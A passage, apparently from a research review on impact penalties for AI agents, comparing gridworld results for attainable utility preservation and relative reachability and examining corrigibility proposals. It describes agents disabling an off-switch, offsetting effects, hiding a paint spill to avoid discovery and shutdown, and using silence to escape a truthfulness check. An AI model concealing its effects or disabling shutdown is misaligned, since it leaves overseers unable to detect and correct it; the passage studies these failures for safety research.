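| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | no | no | no |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | yes | no | no |
| Attainable utility, starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, losses only | no | no | yes |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, no rollouts | no | no | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | yes | no | yes |

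Only the full version of attainable utility preservation passed every test. To pass the off-switch gridworld, the agent has to let the run end without reaching its goal.

The version without rollouts failed because an agent that leaves the switch alone for one step can still disable it on the next. With staying on as the only auxiliary goal and Turner and colleagues' usual discount, the penalty for disabling the switch would be 1 before scaling. It would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with an actual shutdown.

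The two papers report different results for penalties measured from the starting state. In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the off-switch alone under every such penalty, whereas Turner's agent disabled the switch unless the weight μ was above 1. The difference may come from this weight, since Krakovna's group searched over a wide range of μ and Turner's group kept it at 0.67 for this comparison.

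The agents without a penalty never put the vase back in Turner's tests and rarely failed in Krakovna's, so the penalty caused the offsetting. This supports the critics' claim that rewarding an otherwise harmless agent for matching an undisturbed world can make it destructive, and equally supports the reply that whether this happens depends on the choice of baseline.

### Nobody is watching in a gridworld

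These tests are much less informative about hiding from people. The customer in the sushi restaurant eats and the person in Turner's gridworld paces back and forth, but neither watches the agent, remembers what it did or acts differently after finding out, and no square contains a camera or a logbook. Since nobody's behaviour depends on what they know, the agent can't conceal anything.

Covering up is also unrealistically easy. One push returns the vase to the belt, and the world is then almost exactly as it would have been. By Lewis's argument about traces, a real robot would find this much harder. The planning agents had perfect models of their worlds, so they could work out the comparison without error. Krakovna and colleagues described their gridworlds as simplistic and offered the results as a proof of concept. Barnett wasn't sure that such tests were particularly significant, and said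 that intuitive arguments were his main reason for studying impact measures.

The formulas suggest what might happen with observers. Suppose an agent with 30 equally valuable auxiliary goals spills paint, which makes three of them impossible. If nobody notices, R is 0.1. If the operators see the spill and switch the agent off, it can achieve none of the 30, so R is 1. With μ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.067 for a hidden spill and 0.67 for one that people discover. The penalty for not spilling paint is lower still, so the agent does have a reason to avoid the accident. But if the task is worth the spill, the agent gains by hiding it, even with the stepwise baseline and an R that counts gains as well as losses. A test of this would need only a few extra squares and a guard who reacts to what is in view.

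Penalties based on abilities have a further loophole. An agent can sometimes restrict its own future choices, incur one penalty and then move around without incurring more, because it can no longer achieve the auxiliary goals. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* attributes this to the penalty depending on the agent's best possible future behaviour, not to the stepwise baseline resetting every turn, so a different baseline wouldn't fix it.

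### Penalties in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly builds on the stepwise comparison. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it for the reasons Turner's group gave: it penalizes the agent only once for each effect and not at all for inaction. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied a similar penalty to language-model agents. Their penalty uses scores from several overseers in place of auxiliary goals and compares each action with a cautious default, such as doing nothing. An effect that none of the overseers can detect adds nothing to the penalty.

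*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) comes closer to answering the objection. A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi gives the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The low-impact term is a version of attainable utility preservation. It compares the agent's beliefs after an action with its beliefs about the present state, so the agent has no never-activated world to restore.

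The ordering helps because the weights penalize a single lie by more than the agent could gain from a lower impact and a better task result combined. An agent that had cured a patient would therefore not gain by denying it to keep its impact small. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game, the best policy for such an agent is to wait for a person's decision and tell only the truth. If the agent learns the five goals with small errors, its chance of failing stays correspondingly small.

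But the truthfulness term checks only what the agent says. The game allows an empty message, which gets the full truthfulness score because it contains no false sentences. If the truth would lead people to make large changes, the low-impact term can favour saying nothing. Nayebi's design therefore removes the reward for lying about an action, and with it much of the reward for undoing one, but it doesn't require the agent to tell people what they haven't noticed.
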